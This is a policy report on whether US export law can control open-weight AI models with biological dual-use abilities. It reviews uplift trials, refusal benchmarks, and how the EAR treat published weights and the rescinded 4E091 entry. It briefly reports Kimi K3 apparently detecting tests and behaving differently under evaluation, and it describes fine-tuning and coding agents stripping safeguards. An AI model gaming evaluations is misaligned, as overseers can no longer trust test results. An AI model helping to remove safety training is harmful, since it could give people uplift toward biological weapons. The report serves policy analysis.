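# Export Controls on Open-Weight AI Models with Dual-Use Capabilities, and Preparing Them in Advance

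## Open-weight models, dual-use capabilities and how export controls work

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Export controls are laws that require government permission to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to other countries or, in some cases, to share them with foreign nationals at home. These laws are relevant to open-weight models because some AI models have dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that are useful for legitimate work but could also be used to cause serious harm. One much-discussed area is biology, where a model that helps a vaccine laboratory troubleshoot its work with a virus could also help someone who wants to use the virus as a weapon.

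Governments therefore have to decide whether to restrict the export or publication of such models, which legal tools they could use, and when agencies should start preparing. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, requested public comments on the matter in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) and received 332 replies. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), published that July, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The question of timing comes from a proposal made to the government the same year to prepare a control but not impose it yet.

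### Weights, and what a download hands over

An AI model of this kind consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's input. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well, so the weights hold almost everything the model has learned. They are expensive to produce but easy to copy. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The weights of a 40-billion-weight model, at two bytes each, take up about 80 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

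Most people use AI models without having access to the weights. When someone asks Claude, the model family of the US company Anthropic, a question, it goes to computers that the company controls or rents. The model runs there and only the answer comes back. The company can filter the question before it reaches the model, check the answer, keep records, close an account, or replace the model for every user at once. A model whose developer keeps the weights in this way is closed-weight. With an open-weight model, the user downloads the weights and runs the model on their own machine or a rented one, without the developer's involvement.

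The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to releases that include the training data and code with no limits on use. Open-weight release is the fifth level. Most models that people loosely call "open source" belong there, because their developers publish the weights but not the training data or code.

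A developer who regrets an open release can do little about it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the file down, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined user needs only one surviving copy on another site or on somebody's disk. The developer also doesn't learn who is running the model, or for what purpose. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that the developer cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source. (The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.) The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for everyone, while the publisher of an open one can only post a corrected version and hope that people switch, and users who want the flaw can keep the old file.

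A company that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but it cannot reverse a release. A control on publication therefore has to take effect before the upload to keep the weights from spreading.

### Fine-tuning

Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training, on a much smaller set of examples, that adapts a finished model to a particular task. Developers mostly use it for ordinary purposes, such as adapting models to legal drafting, medical note-taking or languages with few speakers. But it can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and one person who has done this can post the altered version for people who couldn't have made it themselves. Developers can also weaken a model's safety training by accident, and Tse and colleagues point to research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets had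 this effect.

Some companies with closed-weight models sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer's examples pass through the company's systems and the fine-tuned model stays there, so the company can still inspect it or switch it off.

How much the loss of control matters depends partly on hardware. The largest open models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that Tse and colleagues think the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Z.AI has an interest in that conclusion, though the point about hardware seems right for the largest models. It applies less to small models, some of which run on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

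### Language models and biological design tools

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a general language model with open weights. Such models learn from text on every subject, and a biologist can ask one to explain a paper, plan an experiment, write analysis code or suggest why a cell culture died. Open models are now only slightly behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached, and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3, 2026.

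A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. One example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, built with the chipmaker NVIDIA and several universities. According to the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), its training data held more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, from over 128,000 genomes. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, according to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*. In an interview with Stanford University (2025), one of its developers compared it to ChatGPT, since Evo 2 can continue the DNA from the beginning of a gene as a chatbot continues a sentence. In tests on BRCA1, a gene associated with breast cancer, Evo 2 also separated benign mutations from potentially harmful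 ones with over 90% accuracy. Its developers published the weights, code and training data together, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026).

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, was early in treating language models and biological design tools as separate risks. He argued that language models may lower the barriers to misuse because they can give untrained people knowledge and, eventually, laboratory help. Combined with design tools, they could also increase the maximum harm that misuse could cause and enable more people to cause harm on that scale.

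Chatbots and design tools also differ in how they can be safeguarded. A developer can train a chatbot to decline a request, but a design tool takes in one string of letters and returns another, with no stated purpose to object to. Evo 2's developers instead left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) recounts how other researchers then fine-tuned the model on 110 harmful human-infecting viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. That is far from designing a new virus, but the researchers could add the missing data back only because they had the weights to retrain.

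Sometimes very little separates the two uses. Chan and colleagues also describe a drug-discovery model whose objective was to minimize toxicity. Researchers reversed the objective, and within hours the model had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known agents. Openness is also common in this field. In a survey cited in the same review, 82.5% of 57 leading biological tools had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of the tools that the surveyors classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

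### What a restriction would cost

A rule against publishing weights would also affect lawful users, who benefit considerably from open models, most obviously through lower prices. In September 2026 the best open model trailed the closed leader by three index points at 60% of the price, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla advocates for open software, and models a few index points apart can differ greatly on a particular task, but the saving is large enough to explain why firms use open models even though they have to buy or rent the hardware.

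Open weights also help protect privacy, because a hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines need not send its records to anyone. Running a model locally also frees users from depending on a supplier who might raise prices, withdraw a product or never offer the right one. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, even without a signal. NTIA credited open weights with reducing the market dominance of a few large developers.

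Researchers also benefit from open weights. Some work on how models function internally requires the weights themselves, which a question-and-answer service does not provide. Access to the weights also lets outsiders test a developer's safety claims and lets security teams rehearse attacks with the same tools an attacker would use. Evo 2's developers said they shared it quickly because it might help fight human disease. These benefits don't settle whether a particular model should be public, but they do mean that a control that restricts harmless models hurts the people who use them, many of whom have no good substitute.

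### An export control, step by step

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use exports. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and the detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department controls weapons exports under a separate regime.

Suppose a US company wants to sell an infrared camera, of a kind used by both firefighters and soldiers at night, to a buyer abroad. The company first checks whether the camera is subject to the EAR, which it almost certainly is. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets their scope, the EAR cover everything in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is, apart from a list of exclusions. Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that the camera needs a license. The company next looks for the camera in the Commerce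 Control List, which describes controlled items in technical detail. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labeled EAR99, and most EAR99 goods ship without a license.

If the camera matches an entry on the list, it may need a license for some countries but not others. Exporters must check the recipient separately. BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations to which exporters may not send specified items without a license, even when other buyers in the same country could receive them without one. The intended use can also trigger the license requirement, as work on biological weapons does.

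When a sale needs a license, the company files an application that names the item, the buyer and the purpose. BIS reviews it with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, then grants it, with or without conditions, or refuses it. A company that ships without the license commits an offense under ECRA, which allows criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil fines or bar the offender from exporting.

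The control still applies to the camera after delivery. It is a reexport if the buyer sends the camera to a third country, and an in-country transfer if a new user takes it over in the same country. Either may need separate permission.

### Exports that never leave the country

A visiting engineer who studies the camera's design in a Texas laboratory can take that knowledge home. The regulations therefore count releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* gives the example of passing infrared camera technology to a Chinese national in the United States, which may require the same license as sending it to China.

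Letting a foreign visitor inspect equipment counts as a release if the inspection reveals controlled technology, and so does a conversation that reveals it. The release is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not apply to naturalized US citizens or US permanent residents, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. Universities, biochemical firms, and medical and computer companies typically apply for deemed export licenses, according to an older BIS page, *Deemed Exports*.

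In export control law, "export" therefore means something closer to "foreign access" than to "shipment". In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two of its models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

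Those were closed-weight models, so Anthropic could shut off access to them. Because a single upload makes an open-weight model available in nearly every country at once, its publisher cannot shut off access afterward and has no specific buyer to name on a license application. The EAR also do not apply to technology or software that someone has already made public without restriction.

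## What open models can do in biology and how well their safeguards hold

Whether export law should cover open models depends on how much they would help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers call this help "uplift" and measure it by comparing what people can do with a model to what they can do with other resources, usually an internet search.

The first studies of whether chatbots could help people misuse biology were small. In a 2023 classroom exercise, non-scientists got chatbots to bring up dual-use information, but no group worked without a chatbot for comparison. RAND, a US research institute, then had 15 teams plan a biological attack, randomly assigning them either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) review both studies in *A Threshold Exceedance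 Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* and note that RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023. With 15 teams, RAND could have detected only a very large effect, and the models are now so old that the result is mainly of historical interest.

### Trials with written plans

Anthropic reported a much larger difference in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the document in which it published the model's test results in May 2025. It gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group an average of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, a 2.53-fold gain. People using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, averaged 42%. These averages had wide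 margins of 11 to 13 points either way, and every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Anthropic had decided beforehand that a gain of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that a gain of five times would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8 times, but close enough that the company could not rule out needing stricter safeguards. Few developers were running such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies that July and listed a trial only for Anthropic. The other six included DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), all of which had published open-weight models.

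Novices with AI also do much better on hard biology questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments on tasks from eight benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems), allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several leading models of 2025, and others had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI. The paper's headline figure, that AI users were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio rather than a ratio of these percentages.

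Novices with AI scored 41% on a test about practical work with dangerous human pathogens, compared with 10% for novices without it and 31% for experts who had the internet but no AI. The experts did better on general molecular biology, scoring 33% compared with 25% for novices with AI. The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so the participants probably weren't using the models as effectively as they could have.

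The largest planning trial found much less uplift. Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 people to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, of whom 139 worked on biology. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject, and each played a lone attacker with $7,500. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. The study counted a gain as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Radiological planning met that standard, but biological planning did not. The experts' average estimates of the chance that a model-assisted biology plan would deliver a weapon went as low as 7%.

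These findings are compatible. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers to difficult questions, and someone can answer many more of those correctly and still write a plan that fails at another step. The Amazon trial also used a standard so strict that a modest gain would have counted as none.

### The laboratory trial

None of those participants had to grow a cell. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), and nobody knew whether this would help a beginner at the bench. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

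*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to pick. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen conversations for dangerous content.

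Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at keeping human cells alive (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

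Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist, but it is weak evidence about smaller effects.

### Tests of open-weight models

The trials since 2025 relied mainly on closed models, and the evidence on open ones comes mostly from written tests. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as good at biology as it could, since somebody else could do the same after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 across four outside biology tests, and better than DeepSeek's R1-0528. Because o3 was among the models in the laboratory trial, that trial is also a rough guide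 to what an open model could have offered a beginner by late 2025.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a much wider comparison. The US company published Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026 and tested it alongside 12 other open models. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, supplied the main biology tests and most of the expert scores.

| Test | Highest score among 13 open models | Kimi K3 | Expert reference |
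|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (routine laboratory knowledge) | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 59.3% | 33% |
| World-Class Biology (advanced research problems) | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 47.9% | 14% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 50.5% | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% (Beam) | 60% | 31% |

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came second on the first two tests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with Beam for third on virology. On the pathogen test, even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%, well above the experts' score. The top five models were within a point of each other, so restricting any one of them would have left four available with nearly the same score.

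The same report shows large differences in what the models refuse. SecureBio's BioTIER test includes 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should decline. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of them, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B 61.3%. The other ten, including Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and the DeepSeek models, refused at most 35.9%. Kimi K3 may also behave differently outside such tests. In *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, the biology software company LatchBio reports that the model showed signs of suspecting a test in 29% of its runs on a different refusal benchmark, nearly eight times the rate of any other model the company tried.

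Reflection AI also ran a trial in which twenty participants without scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial does not support that conclusion. No group used the internet alone, so the trial could not measure uplift over a search engine, and one participant accounted for most of the difference between the two models.

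The company rated Beam's biological risk as limited because the model adds nothing material to what comparable open models already offer. This is a judgment of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that from existing models, the internet and other tools. It is a reasonable way to assess one release, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so many small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any developer being held responsible for it.

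The British and American government testing bodies evaluated Kimi K3 together in July 2026, but they focused on its cyber capabilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The biology scores above therefore come from a competitor, and they do not cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October.

### Refusals and further training

A refusal rate describes the model as its developer published it. Safety training mostly changes how a model responds to requests and leaves much of its knowledge in place, so further training can make that knowledge accessible again. Anyone assessing an open model should therefore assume that a determined user will get past its refusals. Anthropic made the same assumption about its closed model when it gave trial participants a version without safeguards.

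Removing safeguards is also getting easier. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, argues that AI agents that write and run code can help people remove safeguards from open biological models, a task that used to require some skill in machine learning. An open general model could therefore help remove the safeguards from a specialized one.

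Refusals are not very strong in closed models either. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards, even though the questions were about dual-use biology. But the provider of a closed model, unlike that of an open one, can add filters after discovering this. Refusals may also be a poor measure of what a model produces when it answers with biological sequences. Chan and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a language model's tendency to refuse poorly predicted how risky its protein designs were.

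### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. The model then has no hidden ability to uncover, and a user who wants that ability has to find the missing data and train the model on it. Evo 2's developers took this approach, but other researchers partly reversed it by fine-tuning the model.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, built tests of how well a model handles viral sequences, predicts the effects of mutations and predicts virulence. They also test whether filtering its training data still limits those abilities when someone fine-tunes the model to recover them, and conclude that filtering is not enough as the only safeguard. Filtering is weak for design tools because many viral genomes are in public databases,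 and a model that has learned from thousands of other organisms needs relatively little of that data to catch up. For this reason, some governments are considering rules on access to the most sensitive biological data.

Filtering may last longer in a language model, because the relevant knowledge is spread over many kinds of text and restoring it probably takes more material and computing power than restoring one family of sequences. But developers don't always try to remove it. Beam came first on the pathogen test, and the filtering that Reflection AI describes for it dealt mainly with duplicates, personal data and explicit content. The company plans to add detection of individual harms in future models.

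Moonshot did try filtering in a different field, removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. The filter therefore took away much less than general progress had added, presumably because a model that is very good at programming can work out much of what the missing texts would have taught it. The 81% was also measured before anyone had retrained the model. Attack material is easy to find online, and anyone with enough hardware could retrain the model on it, though it is unknown how quickly this would restore the lost points.

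Filtering training data might work better for biology than for hacking, because a model can reason about code more easily than it can deduce the results of experiments it has never read about. This is a guess, and Moonshot's numbers can't confirm it.

### The dispute over laboratory skill

Sceptics accept that models do well on tests but doubt that this matters much. Making a virus takes manual skills, such as keeping a culture sterile or recognising unhealthy cells, that people usually learn by watching someone else. The popularity of YouTube in the laboratory trial fits this view. An attacker would also have to obtain equipment and materials, which Hong and colleagues supplied, so real conditions would be harder than theirs.

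Critics also question the tests themselves. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the Virology Capabilities Test is designed to measure practical knowledge, with questions whose answers should not be on the internet. But picking the right statements from a list is very different from producing a virus. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic announced that it would drop a test in which models design DNA fragments that would evade DNA suppliers' checks, because a high score may not mean that the design would work biologically.

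One reply is that the skill barrier varies by task. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be hard for beginners because it depends on hands-on knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Molecular cloning and virus production were harder than expected, so the results support the sceptics as much as their critics.

A better reply is that the models have improved a great deal since that trial. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* combines several biology tests into one index and shows it rising steadily across generations of models, although the paper agrees that real harm requires physical work. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's reasoning, the company now treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known biological or chemical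 weapons. These models are closed, but open ones have been following within months.

Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. A forum post, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that AI helps experts first and that this help matters more, since experts already have the hands-on skill that the trial's participants lacked. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 gives this some support. The company paired biologists with specialists in using AI and asked them to design a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams of general microbiologists beat all three teams that included plant disease specialists. The teams spent 16 hours on work that graders estimated would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days.

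When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic ran both exercises on its own models, with very few teams. The same system cards also describe the models' limits. In a separate trial with Mythos 5, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. Reviewers found that both models tended to present optimistic plans and revise them only when challenged, and with Mythos 5.1 it was mostly knowledgeable users who caught the mistakes.

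On this evidence, a complete beginner with an AI model still faces a serious barrier in the laboratory. The barrier is probably lower for people with a few years of training, who far outnumber the experts in any one pathogen. Nobody has tested this group on a scale close to that of the beginners' trial.

### What is measured and what is inferred

None of the trials above measured what a person in a laboratory can do with a current open model and no working safeguards, which is the case that matters most for a control on open weights. Reflection AI is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Until such results exist, anyone estimating the risk has to combine test scores for today's open models with a laboratory trial of closed models from 2025. This assumes that better test scores now lead to better results in the laboratory, although they hardly did in that trial.

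The only estimates of how much greater laboratory skill would increase actual harm are forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents predicted that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. In the original trial, the top of the plausible range for a typical task was about half that uplift. The respondents' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, so a repeat with current open models would probably do more to reduce disagreement about the risk than another set of test questions.

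## How US export law treats published model weights

US export law gives the Commerce Department wide power over software and technical knowledge, but the department's regulations stop applying once either is public. A company that emails a model's weights to a laboratory in Brazil has exported them and may need a license, but it doesn't need one to post the same file for anyone to download.

### What the statute allows

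The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets the president control exports of commodities, software and technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises most of that power. Cremean explains in *AI Export Controls* (2025) that ECRA's drafters deliberately left room for broad interpretation. The act covers many sales of AI products.

US agencies normally have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and defend the final version in court if someone sues. ECRA also exempts most BIS rules from these requirements, so the bureau can write a rule and put it into force the same day. A company can still sue on constitutional grounds, but not merely because it thinks the rule is unreasonable. A federal appeals court read this exemption broadly in 2021, in a case about files for 3D-printed guns.

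US export controls already cover some biological knowledge. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) cites proprietary information on how to produce Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza virus or the toxin ricin. In 2021 BIS added certain software for machines that assemble DNA to the controls, after the United States agreed on similar controls with allied governments.

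NTIA's 2024 consultation covered, among other subjects, how much further this authority reaches. In its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that Commerce already has significant power to restrict software and data that pose biosecurity risks. It suggested that the government consider narrow export controls on models with worrying biological abilities if such controls became justified later. The center was mainly concerned about pandemics, and especially about models that would make it much easier to bring back an extinct virus or build an enhanced one.

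Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and his two co-authors extend the argument from a model's weights to its answers. A model trained only on public data can still combine facts in ways that no single source does, and they think the result may count as new, controlled information. If a public chatbot gave such information to a foreign user, the company behind it could be responsible for a deemed export. According to an article in Just Security, people debating AI and export law have mostly ignored this problem and concentrated on chips and weights.

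The theory is plausible for a chatbot that the developer runs, but much harder to apply to an open model, because the developer supplies only the weights and the answer appears on the user's own computer. Publishing the weights of a specialized biological model would take them outside BIS's rules even if BIS considered them controlled information about pathogens. One could argue that they are, since a user can extract such information from them.

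### When weights count as published

A weights file on a server in Virginia is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because it is in the United States. The file is probably classified as EAR99, so the company that holds it can send it to most countries without a license, but not to an embargoed country, an organization on the Entity List, or anyone the company knows will use the file for biological weapons.

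Publishing the file removes it from the EAR. These remaining restrictions then no longer apply, because they cover only items subject to the EAR. For example, after BIS put the Chinese phone maker Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, Huawei lost access to Google's own apps for new phones but could keep using the open-source core of Android.

Section 734.7 of the regulations treats unclassified software or technology as "published" once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section lists ways to do this, including subscriptions anyone can buy, public libraries, conferences open to the interested public, and posting on a website the public can reach. A public download page for model weights fits the last of these. The definition sets no limit on how capable or dangerous the software may be.

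A developer that gives weights only to approved researchers, and forbids them to pass the file on, has not published them. Export law therefore still applies when a developer shares a risky model with a few vetted laboratories, but not when it posts the model for everyone. Many companies post weights under a license that bans certain uses or requires very large businesses to ask permission. These weights probably still count as published, because the terms mostly restrict use rather than dissemination, though the regulations were not written with such licenses in mind.

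Under this definition, weights are unpublished, and subject to the EAR, until they become public. A strict reading would treat the upload as the export of an unpublished item, which could be one basis for an order sent to a company before release. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is more lenient, and describes not requiring licenses for open weights as the agency's "general practice". An agency can change a practice more easily than a regulation, but a company that had relied on this one would have a good argument that the change was unfair.

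### Research, encryption and gun files

A related exclusion, in section 734.8, covers fundamental research. This means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons. Software and technology that arise from it are outside the EAR even before publication, if the researchers intend to publish them. A university group can therefore discuss an unfinished biological design tool with a foreign doctoral student without a deemed export license. The exclusion does not cover controlled material the group receives from others.

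Companies benefit from it much less. Bloomfield and his co-authors note that proprietary information and confidential test results generally don't qualify for either exclusion. A company may therefore need a license to show a Brazilian virologist test results that contain controlled information, even though it can publish the model that produced them without one. This is a problem for safety testing, because many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, and a license can take a month or more while companies try to finish their tests in weeks.

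BIS has made two exceptions to the publication exclusion. One is for strong encryption software, which stays subject to the EAR after publication unless its source code is public and, for non-standard cryptography, the publisher has emailed the code's web address to BIS and the National Security Agency. Before 2021, publishers of standard cryptography had to send this notice too. Compiled software, the form that a computer runs directly, is also exempt if its source code meets these conditions.

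The other exception, added in 2020, covers files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame. These files remain subject to the EAR even when they are posted online for anyone to download.

These exceptions show that BIS can change its own publication exclusion when it thinks a type of software is dangerous enough. A rule for model weights could follow the encryption rule and require little more than notifying the government, or it could follow the gun rule and actually restrict publication. The gun rule was easier to write than an AI rule would be, because a gun file that is ready to print has one obvious function. Model weights can be used for thousands of tasks, and the dangerous ones may show up only in testing.

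### The one control written for weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it dealt with exports of advanced chips, but it also created an entry for model weights on the Commerce Control List, with the export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. The "4" stands for computers and the "E" for technology. By classifying weights as technology, BIS brought them under the deemed export rule, though it exempted foreign employees of companies based in the United States or in 18 allied countries and territories.

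The entry covered closed-weight models that took at least 10^26 operations to train. An operation is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data**

where a unit is typically a word fragment or, for a DNA model, a single chemical letter. A model with one trillion parameters would reach 10^26 after training on about 17 trillion word fragments. Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, comes to about 2 × 10^24, or roughly 2% of the threshold. The entry was therefore a control on the largest general models and would have missed the leading biological design tool even if its developers had kept it closed.

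BIS chose computing power as its measure because it correlates with what a model can do and developers set the amount before training begins. The bureau said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models trained with less computing power were already stored around the world, so controlling them would have achieved little.

Above that line, sending weights to any country required a license, which BIS would normally refuse for most destinations. A license exception let companies based in the 18 allied countries and territories receive weights if they met specified security requirements. If a foreign company trained a closed model of this size using advanced chips covered by US rules, the model's weights were also subject to the EAR. But BIS put no new limits on foreign customers who used a model through an app or programming interface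 without obtaining the weights.

BIS justified this strict rule by noting that a terrorist group that obtained a model's weights once could have the model's full abilities permanently, and that copies could spread anywhere. An open release carries the same risks, yet BIS excluded from the rule any model that its developer had published under section 734.7.

BIS gave two reasons: no known open model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models to be less powerful than the best closed ones. It also concluded that "for now" the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. It cited their value to researchers and noted that many of the best foreign-language translation applications came from small firms working with open models. The government would keep monitoring the risks.

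The second reason is still serious. The first has become less convincing, since the best open model was only about three months behind the leading closed models in December 2026. The difference in computing power is also less reassuring if developers can get more capability from each operation, which BIS itself gave as one reason closed models were ahead.

Two notes to the entry made its scope depend further on published models. Under the first, a closed model made by fine-tuning a published one needed no license if the extra training stayed below a limit, which was the higher of 2 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the operations needed to match the best published model. The second removed closed models from the control if they were trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better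 one was free.

Under the second note, each strong open release would have reduced the number of closed models subject to control. It did not matter who published the open model, so a release by Moonshot in Beijing could have freed an American company's weights from the license requirement. If the rule had still been in force in December 2026, 4E091 would probably have covered only closed models a few months ahead of the best open one.

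### Eighteen months to repeal a rule

Companies never had to comply with the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. The department promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Neither came quickly. BIS sent a rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

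The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, effective November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about foreign companies' remote access to advanced chips. BIS also confirmed in that document that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions that BIS deleted, while a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a rule on foreign-made chips survived. The Commerce Control List therefore no longer has an entry written for the weights of general AI models.

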